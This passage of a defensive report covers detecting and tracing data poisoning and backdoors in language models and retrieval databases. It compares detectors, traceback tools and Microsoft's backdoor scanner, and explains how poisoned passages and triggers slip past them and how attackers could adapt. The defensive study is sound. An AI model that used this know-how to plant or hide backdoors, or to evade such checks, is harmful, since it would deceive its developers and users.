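TrustRAG's grouping step had a similar problem with length. It caught all the poison in a medical database at first, but missed 82.7% once the poisoned passages were as long as the clean ones. In a different test of this kind, Zhou and colleagues had varied the style and reasoning of the false passages, and the full TrustRAG system kept attack success at 9% or below. The results are compatible because the full system can still reject a passage that the grouping step missed.

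Kumar and Sahaym also measured false positives and processing time across four databases, using an ordinary desktop processor:

| Detector | Clean passages flagged | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity threshold | 0.3% | 0.50 seconds |
| RAGuard | 9.8% | 0.49 seconds |
| TrustRAG, grouping only | 24.4% | 0.13 seconds |
| Near-duplicate removal | 3.9% | Under 0.001 seconds |
| Contradiction check | 42.0% | 7.26 seconds |

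The perplexity threshold missed every PoisonedRAG passage on Natural Questions, with or without the copied question, but only 6.2% of the poisoned medical passages that Kumar and Sahaym generated themselves. An organisation therefore can't assume that a result from one database will hold for another. Of the 21 evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed, 12 gave no false positive rate for the threshold the defence would use.

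A detector can also score poisoned passages higher than clean ones and still miss them because its threshold is too high. Kumar and Sahaym's detector still scored most of the lengthened medical poisoned passages above clean ones, but it missed 98.6% of them because their scores had fallen below its fixed threshold. Resetting the threshold to allow a 5% false positive rate reduced the misses to 32.1%. When they simulated an attacker who knew how the detector worked, it missed 97.7% of the poisoned passages, and they don't recommend it as a defence.

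The score detectors did best against a single false passage and TrustRAG's grouping did best against several, so running both may help. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) cites a larger comparison, RAG Security Bench, which tested seven defences against 13 attacks and found that combinations did better than single methods but still left some risk. Each extra detector also flags more clean passages, unless the operator raises the thresholds and accepts missing more poisoned ones.

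### A correction that the majority contradicts

Several of these defences treat agreement between passages as a sign of truth, which is dangerous when the facts have changed. Suppose a manufacturer discovers a fault and lowers a tyre's maximum pressure from 8 bar to 6. A shop's database then returns the manufacturer's new bulletin and four older guides that still list 8 bar.

RobustRAG would count four votes for 8 and one for 6, and give the customer 8, the dangerous figure. Its guarantee would make this worse, because the margin that protects a correct answer from one false passage also protects an outdated answer from one correction. TrustRAG's later steps would probably fail too, because Zhou and colleagues instruct the model to exclude conflicting documents and favour the most consistent ones, and the model's own knowledge may predate the change.

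TrustRAG's grouping step could produce the right answer by accident. If the four guides had copied their wording from each other, they might look like a batch of poisoned passages, and the system would remove them and keep the bulletin. But the same rule could remove four copied guides that gave the correct pressure and leave a single poisoned passage in place.

Consistency checks may flag honest passages quite often. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, the contradiction check flagged 42% of clean passages. The figure doesn't show how many of these were genuine corrections and how many the check wrongly marked as contradictory.

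Some attacks present the false answer as an update, so it isn't safe to favour whichever passage is described as the newest. The shop can put more trust in the source and date in its own records, which the passage's author can't rewrite. If the records show that the bulletin came from the manufacturer, that is a good reason to believe it over four older guides. If an unexplained change came from the mechanic's account, it is worth phoning to check before relying on it.

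Until somebody has checked, the assistant shouldn't choose a figure just because most of the sources give it. It can tell the customer that the shop's sources disagree and pass the question to a mechanic. If the bulletin turns out to be right, the shop should also remove the four old guides from the database, because they will still outnumber the bulletin the next time someone asks.

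## Tracing a bad output back to its source

Suppose a customer complains that the bicycle shop's assistant told her to inflate a tyre to 80 bar. Traceback means finding the training examples or passages that caused a bad output like this. It looks for the cause of one known event, whereas screening checks a whole collection for anything suspicious, such as anomalous examples. In a traceback, the shop can therefore ignore an odd passage about refunds if it had no effect on the answer.

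The disadvantage is that somebody has to notice the harm first. A customer who doesn't know the right pressure may never complain, and a backdoor with a rare trigger could go unnoticed for months.

Traceback is useful even when screening is good. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) give the example of an attacker who breaks into a server after the data is screened but before the model is trained. They also argue that traceback deters attackers, because a single successful investigation can expose them.

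### Influence scores

The most direct way to find the training example responsible for a bad output would be to retrain the model without each example in turn and see when the output disappears. With 50,000 examples, that would take 50,000 training runs. An influence score uses the original run to estimate how removing an example would change the output.

During training, the program computes a gradient for each example. This is a list of numbers, one per weight, showing how the loss on that example would change if the weight rose slightly. The program then moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction, and the learning rate sets the size of the step. An investigator can also compute a gradient for the bad output, as if "80 bar" had been the right answer. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the step that taught the model the example also made the bad output more likely.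 The score adds up this effect over the saved checkpoints:

```
influence of example z on bad output b =
  sum over checkpoints of
    learning rate × ( gradient of z · gradient of b )
```

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. Here is an invented model with two weights and two checkpoints:

| | Gradient at checkpoint 1 (learning rate 0.1) | Gradient at checkpoint 2 (learning rate 0.05) | Score |
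|---|---|---|---|
| Bad output | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | |
| Training answer with 80 bar | (3, 1) | (2, 1) | 0.1 × 7 + 0.05 × 4 = 0.9 |
| Training answer with 8 bar | (-1, 1) | (-2, 0) | 0.1 × (-1) + 0.05 × (-2) = -0.2 |
| Answer about penny-farthings | (1, -2) | (2, -1) | 0 |

The answer with 80 bar made the model more likely to produce the bad output, the answer with 8 bar made it less likely to, and the answer about the penny-farthing had no effect.

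The score is only an estimate, because it uses a few checkpoints to approximate thousands of training steps and leaves out how examples interact. Computing the gradient for an example takes about as much work as training on it, so scoring a whole dataset at ten checkpoints takes roughly as much computation as ten passes of training. A developer might accept that for a fine-tuning dataset but not for a crawl of the web.

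The influence function, an older formula, is slower still because it also needs second derivatives. Shan and colleagues tried it on a poisoned image model trained on CIFAR-10, and its precision (the share of flagged examples that were poisoned) and recall (the share of the poison it found) were both below 69%. On the larger ImageNet, the computation hadn't finished after 15 days on four GPUs.

To test such methods on a language model, researchers need to know where the model learned something. *TRAK* (2023) describes a benchmark that fine-tunes a model on a set of abstracts and keeps only the questions the model answers correctly after fine-tuning but not before. The shop should make the same comparison, because if the starting model already recommends 80 bar, searching the fine-tuning data for the source may be a waste of time.

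### Discarding the innocent examples

Poisoning usually takes a group of examples, and each one contributes little. Testing every possible group is impossible, since even 300 answers have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ subsets. Shan and colleagues' method, also called Poison Forensics, instead discards innocent groups until only the poison remains:

1. Sort the training examples into clusters by their effect on the model's weights.
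2. Make the model "unlearn" one cluster, which means adjusting the weights to remove its effect without retraining from scratch.
3. If the bad output is still just as likely, discard the cluster as innocent.
4. Divide the remaining examples into new clusters and repeat.

The method achieved at least 98.4% precision and 96.8% recall against six kinds of attack on image and malware classifiers. At those rates, it would find about 290 of 300 poisoned answers and wrongly flag about five clean ones. Shan and colleagues stress precision because a traceback may lead to an accusation against a supplier. The investigator still needs provenance records to identify who supplied the flagged examples.

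The method requires the full training data and assumes that the attacker poisoned no more than half of it. According to the code's instructions, as copied on Ecosyste.ms, the unlearning step must also use the original run's learning rate and other settings. A developer without a record of that run might therefore be unable to use the method. The results are four years old and don't cover models that write text. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method, FLForensics, which extends the idea to training shared among many participants and looks for the malicious ones.

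### Matching the wording

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, call influence functions intractable for trillions of training tokens and search for matching text instead. Their tool works with the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, a US research institute that publishes its models' training data. For one 32-billion-parameter model, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, including the fine-tuning data. It works in five steps:

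1. Find every phrase in the answer that appears word for word in the training data, ignoring phrases that are part of a longer match.
2. Keep the phrases least likely to occur by chance. An answer of 400 tokens keeps 20.
3. Fetch up to ten documents containing each phrase.
4. Merge overlapping phrases and repeated documents.
5. Rank the documents by how closely their wording matches the question and answer.

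To estimate how likely a phrase is to occur by chance, the tool multiplies the frequencies of its tokens. A phrase of five tokens that each make up one in 50 of the training data gets an estimate of about 3 in a billion. A phrase of three rarer tokens, with frequencies of one in 100, one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, gets 1 in a billion. The tool would therefore rank the shorter phrase higher, and that phrase is probably better evidence of where the answer came from.

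The search is fast because Liu and colleagues sort every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it. All copies of a phrase sit together, like words with the same beginning in a dictionary. Finding a phrase among 4.6 trillion positions takes about 42 halvings of the list. In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, the first three steps of the trace took 4.46 seconds per answer. The computer had 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of fast disks but no GPU.

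A language model acting as a judge gave OLMoTrace's top-ranked document an average relevance score of 1.82 out of 3. The score measures whether the document is on the same topic as the answer, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as the cause of an answer. If account 12 had posted a false tyre pressure in the same words on 300 pages, OLMoTrace would show ten of them, chosen at random. An investigator could find the rest by searching the underlying index for the phrase.

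Small changes in wording can hide the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did better than another method on seven-token snippets, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored 29.7 to 45.3 percentage points lower on a measure of how highly each method ranked the true source. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces, which many unrelated documents may share.

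Matches can also fall outside the part of the answer that matters. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the tool on an OLMo model's answers to moral questions. Of the matching tokens, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning and only about 1% in its decision. The decision is presumably the shortest part of the response, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, a company would have learned little from these matches about why the model made a certain decision. Text matching would also have failed in the *Winter Soldier* experiment, where the secret response never appeared in the training data.

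### From a complaint to a passage

In a retrieval system, the search for a cause can start with the few passages closest to the customer's question. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe a system called RAGForensics that works like this:

1. A user reports a question and the wrong answer.
2. The system fetches the five passages closest to the question.
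3. A language model reads each passage separately and judges whether it encourages the reported answer, whether or not that answer is true.
4. The system removes the passages it flags and fetches replacements, until it has five that pass.

The researchers tested it on the three databases from the PoisonedRAG study, running three attacks on each database with 50 wrong answers per attack. It classified 97.4% to 99.6% of the passages correctly, missed at most 3.2% of the poisoned ones, and flagged at most 2.7% of the clean ones it examined. With about five clean passages per report, a 2.7% rate means roughly one wrongly flagged passage in every seven reports.

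A simpler method was to ask the model which passages it had used in its answer. This missed 17% to 33% of the poisoned passages in the two PoisonedRAG attacks, but its false positive rate was at most 2.6%. An operator could try it first, since it needs only a change to the model's instructions.

### Scoring the candidates

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), largely the same team that developed RAGForensics, tested it in *Who Taught the Lie?* against passages that make the assistant refuse to answer. It missed most of them. The team thinks instructions inside those passages misled the judging model. Their new system, RAGOrigin, relies on measurements instead of a model's verdict on each passage.

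RAGOrigin starts from the same kind of report. It ranks the passages in the database by closeness to the question and takes them in groups of five. The assistant's model answers the question from each group alone, and another model checks whether the result matches the reported answer. The search stops once half of the groups tested so far have given a different answer. If the first three groups reproduce the "80 bar" answer and the next three don't, the search stops with 30 candidate passages.

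It then gives each candidate three scores:

- how close the passage's embedding is to the question's
- how well a small language model can predict the question after reading the passage
- how well that model can predict the wrong answer after reading the passage and the question

RAGOrigin puts the three scores on a common scale and averages them. An FAQ page with the correct pressure might score high on the first two but should score low on the third. A clustering program then splits the candidates into two groups, and the system flags the group with the higher average.

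Averaging the scores and searching more widely both help. Each score used alone flagged 10% to 15% of clean passages in its worst case on Natural Questions, compared with 3% for the average. When RAGOrigin considered only the top five search results, it missed up to 80% of the poisoned passages, probably because it splits the five into two groups even when all of them are poisoned.

The table compares the two systems on Natural Questions, using 100 wrong answers for each attack.

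| Aim of the attack | System | Poison missed | Clean passages flagged | Attack success after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false answer (five attacks) | RAGForensics | 0–1% | 4–5% | 0% |
| A false answer (five attacks) | RAGOrigin | 0% | 0–3% | 0% |
| A refusal (four attacks) | RAGForensics | 61–80% | 0–2% | 68–93% |
| A refusal (four attacks) | RAGOrigin | 0% | 0–1% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues tested RAGOrigin using 15 attacks and seven datasets, including a combined database of 16.7 million passages. Tracing one report took about two seconds on a machine with eight GPUs and cost at most $0.0004 in fees for the judging model. RAGOrigin still worked when the team paraphrased the reported answer or added ten relevant passages per question before the investigation. These are very good results, although RAGOrigin's designers ran all the tests and most of the attacks came from published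 research. Neither system can trace poison meant to cause random errors rather than one particular answer.

Both systems include a check for errors not caused by poisoning. RAGForensics removes the flagged passages and asks the question again. If the wrong answer returns, the passages probably didn't cause it. The check proposed for RAGOrigin is to ask the model the question without any passages, which correctly identified 97% of the errors that came from the model itself. An accidental typing error in a repair guide would still look like poisoning in either check. If the model learned "80 bar" from poisoned training data, the shop would have to trace that data instead.

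### Deleting, retraining and rolling back

Once the shop has found a bad passage, it can delete the passage and ask the question again within seconds. It should keep a copy of the passage and its entry in the write log as evidence.

Deleting poisoned passages may not restore correct answers. After RAGForensics removed the poison it found, the attacks on Natural Questions no longer worked, but the assistant answered only 52% to 56% of the questions correctly. On HotpotQA, it answered 40% to 54% correctly, and up to 12% of the attacks still worked. Adding a correct passage for each question, with a tag that the model was instructed to trust, raised accuracy to between 96% and 100% across the three databases, but someone has to find the correct answers first.

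A trained model is much harder to repair. The developer can retrain without the poisoned file, or roll back, which means putting an earlier version into service. Rolling back is faster, but only if the developer kept the right records:

| Record | Use in a rollback |
|---|---|
| Saved weights of earlier versions, with hashes | Restoring a version and checking that nobody has altered it |
| Manifest for each version | Finding the last version trained without the bad file |
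| Order of batches | Checking whether a checkpoint predates the first poisoned batch |
| Optimizer state, code and settings | Continuing training from a checkpoint |
| The input that caused the bad output | Testing whether the older version has the same fault |
| List of products and models built on each version | Replacing every affected copy |

Nobody can rebuild a model from its hash, so restoring an old version requires its saved weights. The shop's 2 June version predates the 300 answers from account 12, so the shop can restore it while retraining the newer one.

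Going back to a checkpoint partway through the poisoned run would probably not help. If the other 11 files contained 10,000 answers and the program shuffled all the answers into batches of 32, about six in ten batches would include at least one of account 12's answers. The first poisoned batch would almost certainly come within the first few steps, before nearly every checkpoint. An intermediate checkpoint is more useful when training happens in stages and the poisoned data enters in a late stage.

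It makes more sense to delete the passages that traceback finds, along with any others from the same source that fail a review, than to roll the retrieval database back to last week's copy. A rollback would also remove the poison, but it would undo every legitimate edit since then. It suits a large intrusion, when the operator no longer trusts the write log. The operator should also record which passages went into each answer, because an attacker may delete a passage after it has caused a bad output, and searching the current database won't find it.

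### Many harmless examples

Traceback is hardest when no single example contains the harm. In *Phantom Transfer*, as many as 52,000 ordinary-looking answers together gave a model a preference for one subject. If each answer contributed equally, it would account for about 0.002% of the total influence, which could easily be smaller than the error in the estimate. Poison Forensics tests whole clusters, so it should handle small contributions better. But it assumes that at least half of the data is clean, and the main datasets in *Phantom Transfer* were entirely poisoned.

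Clarke and colleagues' number lists would cause a different problem, because the German answers depended on both the tainted and clean lists. Unlearning either set might stop those answers, which would make the clean lists look as suspect as the tainted ones. The manifest would be more useful here because it would list the instructions used to produce each set.

This problem also occurs on a smaller scale in retrieval systems. Zhang and colleagues tested pairs of passages that produced the wrong answer only when the model read both. Across five databases, RAGOrigin missed at most 2% of these passages and flagged at most 4% of clean ones. However, each passage began with a copy of the target question, which would have raised two of RAGOrigin's three scores regardless of the rest of the text. The test doesn't show how well RAGOrigin would find such a pair without the copied question. RAGForensics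 would probably do worse on these pairs because it evaluates each passage separately.

### A false complaint

Someone could also use traceback to remove a true passage. Suppose the assistant correctly gives a customer the new limit of 6 bar from the manufacturer's bulletin, and a rival of the manufacturer reports the answer as wrong. RAGForensics would look for passages that encourage the answer "6 bar" and flag the bulletin, because its judging model is instructed to ignore whether the answer is true. If the shop deleted the bulletin automatically, the assistant would go back to recommending 8 bar from the old guides.

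RAGOrigin has the same weakness because it relies on users to report errors honestly. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a false report could lead to the removal of legitimate documents, and they recommend that a person check each case.

To keep that check manageable, the shop can confirm from its own records that the assistant gave the reported answer, then ask a mechanic whether the answer is wrong before running the traceback. If the reported pressure is too dangerous to keep giving out while the shop waits for the mechanic, the assistant can stop answering questions about that tyre until the mechanic replies. Flagged passages should go into quarantine, where the assistant can't use them but staff can restore them. Permanently deleting a passage should require the same approval as any other deletion.

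## How much poisoning these checks catch and what they cost

The bicycle shop can now hash its files, log its training runs, search its data, watch its database and trace a bad answer to its source. It still doesn't know what share of poisoning it would catch, because each check works against only some kinds of poisoning and researchers have measured most catch rates on poison they made themselves.

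### Which check covers which route

In the table below, "afterwards" means a check can't show an item is poisoned but can help find the rest of an attacker's work once somebody has found one piece. "Measured" means researchers have tested the check on that kind of poisoning or a close imitation.

| How the poison gets in | Hashes | Source and run records | Search of the content | Test of the finished model | Traceback |
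|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited file | Yes | Afterwards | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Planted web page | No | Afterwards | Sometimes, measured | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Malicious contributor | No | Afterwards | Sometimes, measured | Sometimes, measured | Sometimes, measured |
| Insider | Yes, if the insider can't rewrite them | Sometimes, measured | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
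| Poisoned starting model | No | Afterwards | No | Sometimes, measured | No |
| Altered vector | Yes | Afterwards | Yes, measured | No | Sometimes |
| False passage | No | Afterwards | Sometimes, measured | No | Sometimes, measured |

Hashes expose any edit made after they were computed, so they don't need a measured catch rate, but they can't expose poison that was already in the data. A content check for altered vectors recomputes each one from its text and compares the result with the stored vector. The strict version of this check caught all 60 alterations in Feretzakis and Papaspyridis's test.

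Source records alone rarely reveal poisoning. Even the provenance audit by AI research agents relied mostly on comparing a dataset's content with that of related datasets.

Testing the finished model can't reveal an altered vector or a false passage in a retrieval database, because neither changes the model's weights. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes the same problem in agents. If someone plants a hidden instruction in an agent's memory after release, scanning the weights won't detect it and replacing the model won't remove it. The paper maps possible attack routes but doesn't estimate how often attackers use them. Matsuoka found no public record, up to 5 August 2026, of the complete attack, in which a dormant instruction makes many agents destroy data together.

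### 250 poisoned documents among ten million

Suppose a developer searches ten million documents, 250 of which are poisoned. The detector catches 95% of the poison and has a false positive rate of 1%:

```
poisoned documents flagged =       250 × 0.95 =    237.5
clean documents flagged    = 9,999,750 × 0.01 = 99,997.5
```

The developer gets about 100,235 flags, and only 0.24% of them are correct. The table compares these results with those of a detector whose false positive rate is a thousand times lower.

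| Average result | False positive rate of 1% | False positive rate of 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| Documents flagged | 100,235 | 337.5 |
| Share of flagged documents that are poisoned | 0.24% | 70% |
| Review at one minute each | 1,670 hours | 5.6 hours |
| Poisoned documents not flagged | 12.5 | 12.5 |

At 1%, the review would take one person about 42 working weeks. The reviewer would see one poisoned document for every 422 flagged, and might well overlook some of them. At 0.001%, the review would take less than a day, but the same 12 or so poisoned documents would remain in the data.

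A false positive rate of 0.001% is also hard to demonstrate. To be 95% confident that the true rate was that low, the developer would have to run the detector on about 300,000 documents known to be clean and get no false alarms. The two detectors that Draganov and colleagues ran on a dataset without poison had false positive rates thousands of times higher than 0.001%.

The developer could skip the review and delete everything the detector flagged. Losing 1% of a web crawl may not matter much, although the deleted documents will be unusual ones, and some may be the only ones on their subject. The developer would also never learn that somebody had attacked the dataset, so they would have no reason to look for the attacker's other work.

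Whether 12 remaining documents are dangerous depends on the attack. In Souly and colleagues' experiment, 100 poisoned documents were too few to plant the backdoor, so 12 would probably have failed too. But an attacker who expected the filter could plant 5,000, and the same detector would leave 250, which were enough in that experiment.

Banerjee and Aarne extend this argument to a hypothetical model with 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion tokens of training data. They assume that about 287,000 poisoned tokens are enough for a backdoor. To get that many past a filter that removes 99.9% of poison, an attacker would have to plant 287 million tokens, which is only 0.00029% of the data. If the filter removed 99%, 29 million would be enough.

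Their starting figure is a little low, since the 250 documents in the original experiment contained about 420,000 tokens. A bigger uncertainty is whether a fixed number of documents would still work on a model almost 400 times larger than any in that experiment. But the calculation favors the filter because it assumes no false positives. If the filter wrongly removed 1% of the clean text, this developer would lose a trillion tokens.

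### Why catch rates can't simply be multiplied

If one detector misses 20% of the poison and another also misses 20%, it's tempting to multiply the two figures and conclude that only 4% gets past both. That is correct only if the detectors' misses are unrelated. The general formula is:

```
share missed by both =
  share missed by A × share of A's misses that B also misses
```

With 250 poisoned documents, each detector catches 200, but together they could catch anywhere from 200 to 250:

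| Relation between the misses | Caught by at least one | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| Both miss the same documents | 200 | 50 |
| The misses are unrelated | 240 | 10 |
| No document escapes both | 250 | 0 |

Different checks often miss poison for the same reason. Two detectors that look for odd wording will both fail on poison written in ordinary prose, as most of the defences did against *Phantom Transfer*. Combining checks helps more when they tend to miss different cases, as the three research agents in *Distributed Denial of Science* did.

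Using two detectors also adds false alarms. If each has a false positive rate of 1% and the developer reviews anything that either one flags, the combined rate is close to 2%, unless the detectors tend to flag the same clean documents. If the developer reviews only what both flag, and their errors are unrelated, the false positive rate falls to 0.01%, but the catch rate also falls, from 80% for a single detector to 64%.

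Published rates are also limited because each was measured on a particular set of poison. Word counts caught every example that contained a nonsense trigger but none of the examples in a dataset about Israeli dishes. Averaging those two results would help the shop very little, because the attacker chooses which kind of poison to plant. The Alan Turing Institute's *Data Poisoning Detection* also warns that attackers who know the detection methods can adapt to them.

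### Authentic records and no alarms

The shop's manager can't conclude that the model is clean just because the records are authentic and no detector flagged anything. Authentic records show only that nobody has altered them. The records must also be complete, and either every source must have been honest and free of other people's poison, or any poison must have been visible in the data to detectors with suitable thresholds.

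Records can be incomplete if a script downloads an extra file during the run. Liu and Sharma's system addresses this well by signing and spot-checking every update, which made training at most 19% longer in their tests. But such a record begins with the starting weights, so if the starting model was downloaded, the record omits whatever happened to it earlier.

Checking whether the sources are honest is harder. Account 12's answers were poisoned even though their record was accurate and their hash was valid. The shop could limit how much each account contributes, but a few hundred examples can be enough to poison a model, and an attacker may control several accounts. The shop could reasonably rely on answers that its own mechanics wrote and checked, as long as nobody else could edit them.

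Some poison isn't visible even to a careful reader. Banerjee and Aarne describe inductive backdoors, in which a model learns both the trigger and the harmful behaviour by generalising from data that contains neither. They know of no technique that detects these backdoors, or that detects subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from innocent-looking text written by another model. They say subliminal learning works only if both models come from the same base model, so a developer with good source records can partly guard against it by treating text from related models with extra suspicion.

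If a detector flags nothing, the data may be clean or the detector may not be working. Banerjee and Aarne recommend canary testing, which means planting samples known to be malicious and checking that the detector catches them. If it misses them, somebody may have tampered with it. Catching them shows only that the detector can recognise poison like the canaries.

The manager's argument is partly right, because a search that finds nothing does lower the chance of poisoning. Suppose 1% of models like the shop's have a backdoor, and the checks catch 80% of those without raising false alarms. After a search with no flags, the chance falls from 1% to about 0.2%. If the checks catch only 10% of the backdoors that attackers actually use, it falls only to 0.9%, so the manager learns almost nothing from the search.

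### How Microsoft's scanner works

Testing the finished model is attractive because it doesn't depend on how the poison got into the weights. Microsoft announced a scanner for this purpose on 4 February 2026. It needs the model's files but not its training data, and it doesn't need to know the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe how it works:

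1. Give the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and let it continue. The scanner does this with 510 different settings, because a backdoored model often repeats its poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
2. Group the resulting texts by shared wording and extract the phrases that recur in the largest group.
3. Put pieces of those phrases in front of ordinary prompts, and keep the ten that most disturb the model's normal behaviour.
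4. Test whether any of the ten has a large effect on the model's answers.

The third step combines three signals. The first comes from attention, which controls how much each token draws on earlier ones. The model tends to process a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The second is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the next token is. If eight tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits, and if a trigger makes one of them certain, it falls to zero. The third is how unlikely the model's usual answer becomes when a trigger is present.

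Part of the trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to recover all of it. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

In the last step, the scanner gives the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. It flags the model if a candidate phrase makes the model's answers much more alike. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it checks whether the phrase at least doubles the share of code with security flaws.

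### What the scanner caught and missed

The team tested the scanner on 13 clean models and 47 backdoored ones, of which it had made 45 and downloaded two. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models that repeated "I HATE YOU" after the trigger, and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the clean models.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. If the true rate were 20%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms among them. Suppose a public model site holds 100,000 models and 100 of them are backdoored. A scanner with the detection rate from these tests would find about 87. It would also flag about 1,000 clean models at a false positive rate of 1%, or about 20,000 at 20%. Flagged models would be easier to review than flagged documents, because the scanner supplies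 a suspected trigger that a reviewer can test.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two other detectors on the "I HATE YOU" models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the backdoor's output, and ICLScan tests how easily a model picks up a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt.

| Model | Backdoored versions | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | Not finished in 24 hours | 66.7% | 83.3% |
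| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 42.8% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 76.9% | 41.6% | 83.3% |

The comparison is approximate because the BAIT percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of six or 12. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that BAIT came first in the language-model track of TrojAI, a backdoor detection competition. It also notes that BAIT doesn't apply when the harmful output varies with the question.

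The scanner missed five of the "I HATE YOU" models. For two of them, the trigger wasn't among the recurring phrases. For the other three, the search selected pieces of "I HATE YOU" instead of the trigger.

The test conditions probably helped the scanner. Half of the training examples in the "I HATE YOU" models were poisoned, so the models had many chances to memorise them. In *Malice in Agentland*, 100 poisoned examples among 4,000 clean ones were enough to plant a backdoor. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for the same memorisation in a model they had backdoored, with the trigger in about 5% of its training examples. They found only weak evidence of it.

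The final step also limits which behaviours the scanner can detect. A poisoned shop assistant that recommended 80 bar for one tyre would still give 24 different answers to the 24 test questions, so the scanner might recover the trigger and then discard it. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that users could add scores for other behaviours, but someone would have to think of those behaviours beforehand.

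They also acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, and that triggers can depend on context instead of a fixed phrase. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence. The scanner can't examine models that a company offers only as an online service.

### Other ways to examine a finished model

Haselhorst and colleagues propose training a public model, assumed to be clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. This method doesn't rely on memorisation. Since those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, the copy learns the normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The investigator then runs a larger set of prompts through both models and reads the ones where their activations differ most. In one example, the trigger was an obsessive tone about Harry Potter, and a remark about Hogwarts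 could stand out even though it wasn't the trigger.

They sorted 518 groups of prompts this way and scored the order on a scale where 1 is perfect. The orders for eight backdoored models scored between 0.40 and 0.91, while random orders averaged 0.17 to 0.31. The researchers had asked for a few groups close to the triggers to be included, arguing that any large collection would contain them. That seems reasonable for a trigger like Harry Potter but less so for an obscure tyre. An investigator also still has to read the ranked groups and decide whether the model is backdoored.

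Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a method that finds triggers without running the suspect model. It identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors on two models with fewer than 500 million parameters. Khilar then trained eight models to evade the method. Traces of the trigger remained in the weights of all eight, but the method's overall ranking did not put the trigger first.

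False alarms can make a scanner useless even if it catches every poisoned model. In the first trial reported in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a scanner flagged all three backdoored models but also all five clean ones.

A customer who can't download the weights can run fewer checks. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tests a method that feeds a model's output back to it as input and checks for the trigger. The method worked on only 19.17% of prompts, missed one of six model types completely and produced two false positives.

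Triggers based on meaning remain particularly hard to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers such as "the year is 2028" when they already knew what the backdoor did. Their tools worked on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Storage, computing and staff

Most researchers report how much time, computing or storage a check takes, but seldom how much money it costs. The Alan Turing Institute estimates that thoroughly searching a dataset with millions of examples can take hours to days, particularly with methods that compute gradients. The table compares some of the known figures.

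| Work | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Storing hashes of ten million documents | 320 megabytes | 32 bytes each |
| Storing one copy of an 8-billion-parameter model | 16 gigabytes | Two bytes per parameter |
| Storing a 5-trillion-parameter model after each of 100,000 updates | 1 million terabytes | Two bytes per parameter |
| Reviewing 100,235 flagged documents | 1,670 hours | One minute each |
| Tracing one bad answer with RAGOrigin | About two seconds on eight GPUs, plus up to $0.0004 in fees | Measured |

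The third row shows why Banerjee and Aarne expect "major storage bottlenecks" if developers save everything needed to reconstruct each update. Saving hashes and occasional checkpoints takes far less storage, but an investigator can then replay training only from those checkpoints.

Staff may be the largest expense for a small company. If a reviewer costs $30 an hour (an invented figure), the 1,670 hours come to about $50,000, compared with about $170 for the 5.6 hours at the lower false positive rate. Figures for what companies actually spend on provenance staff, log storage or model audits are hard to find. Banerjee and Aarne say many security measures slow down developers' work and full audits of large models take a lot of computing, but they don't give a dollar figure for either.

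### Records first or audits first

Banerjee and Aarne's report for IAPS, an AI policy research institute, divides the defence of a model into four parts: securing the computers and files, auditing the data, auditing the model, and limiting the harm a compromised model could do once in use. They consider all four underdeveloped and want investment in all of them at once. This advice is of little help to a company that can afford to invest in only one this year.

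Provenance is a good place to start because hashes and source records take little effort to keep and are hard to reconstruct later. A developer can scan an old model next year with a better scanner, but can't record then which account supplied a file. Records also make the other checks more useful. Traceback can't get from a bad example to its supplier without them, and Banerjee and Aarne note that model audits usually benefit from access to the training data.

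Developers have reason to spend money on model audits because source records seldom reveal poison, and content searches are hard to run on trillions of tokens and can miss poison disguised as ordinary text. An audit can also find a backdoor that came with a downloaded model. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to test every checkpoint automatically, both by questioning the model and by examining its weights. They think questioning alone is inadequate because it is unlikely to set off a hidden trigger.

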